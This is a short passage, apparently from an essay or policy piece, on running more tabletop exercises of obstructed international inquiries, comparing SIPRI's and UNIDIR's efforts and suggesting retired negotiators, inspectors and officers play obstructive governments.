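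Twenty games would take far more work than SIPRI's two days in Stockholm, though UNIDIR has already run six exercises with almost 200 people. Serving diplomats might be reluctant to reveal how their governments would obstruct an inquiry. Retired negotiators, inspectors and officers could play obstructive governments more freely, and some of them have seen real inquiries obstructed.
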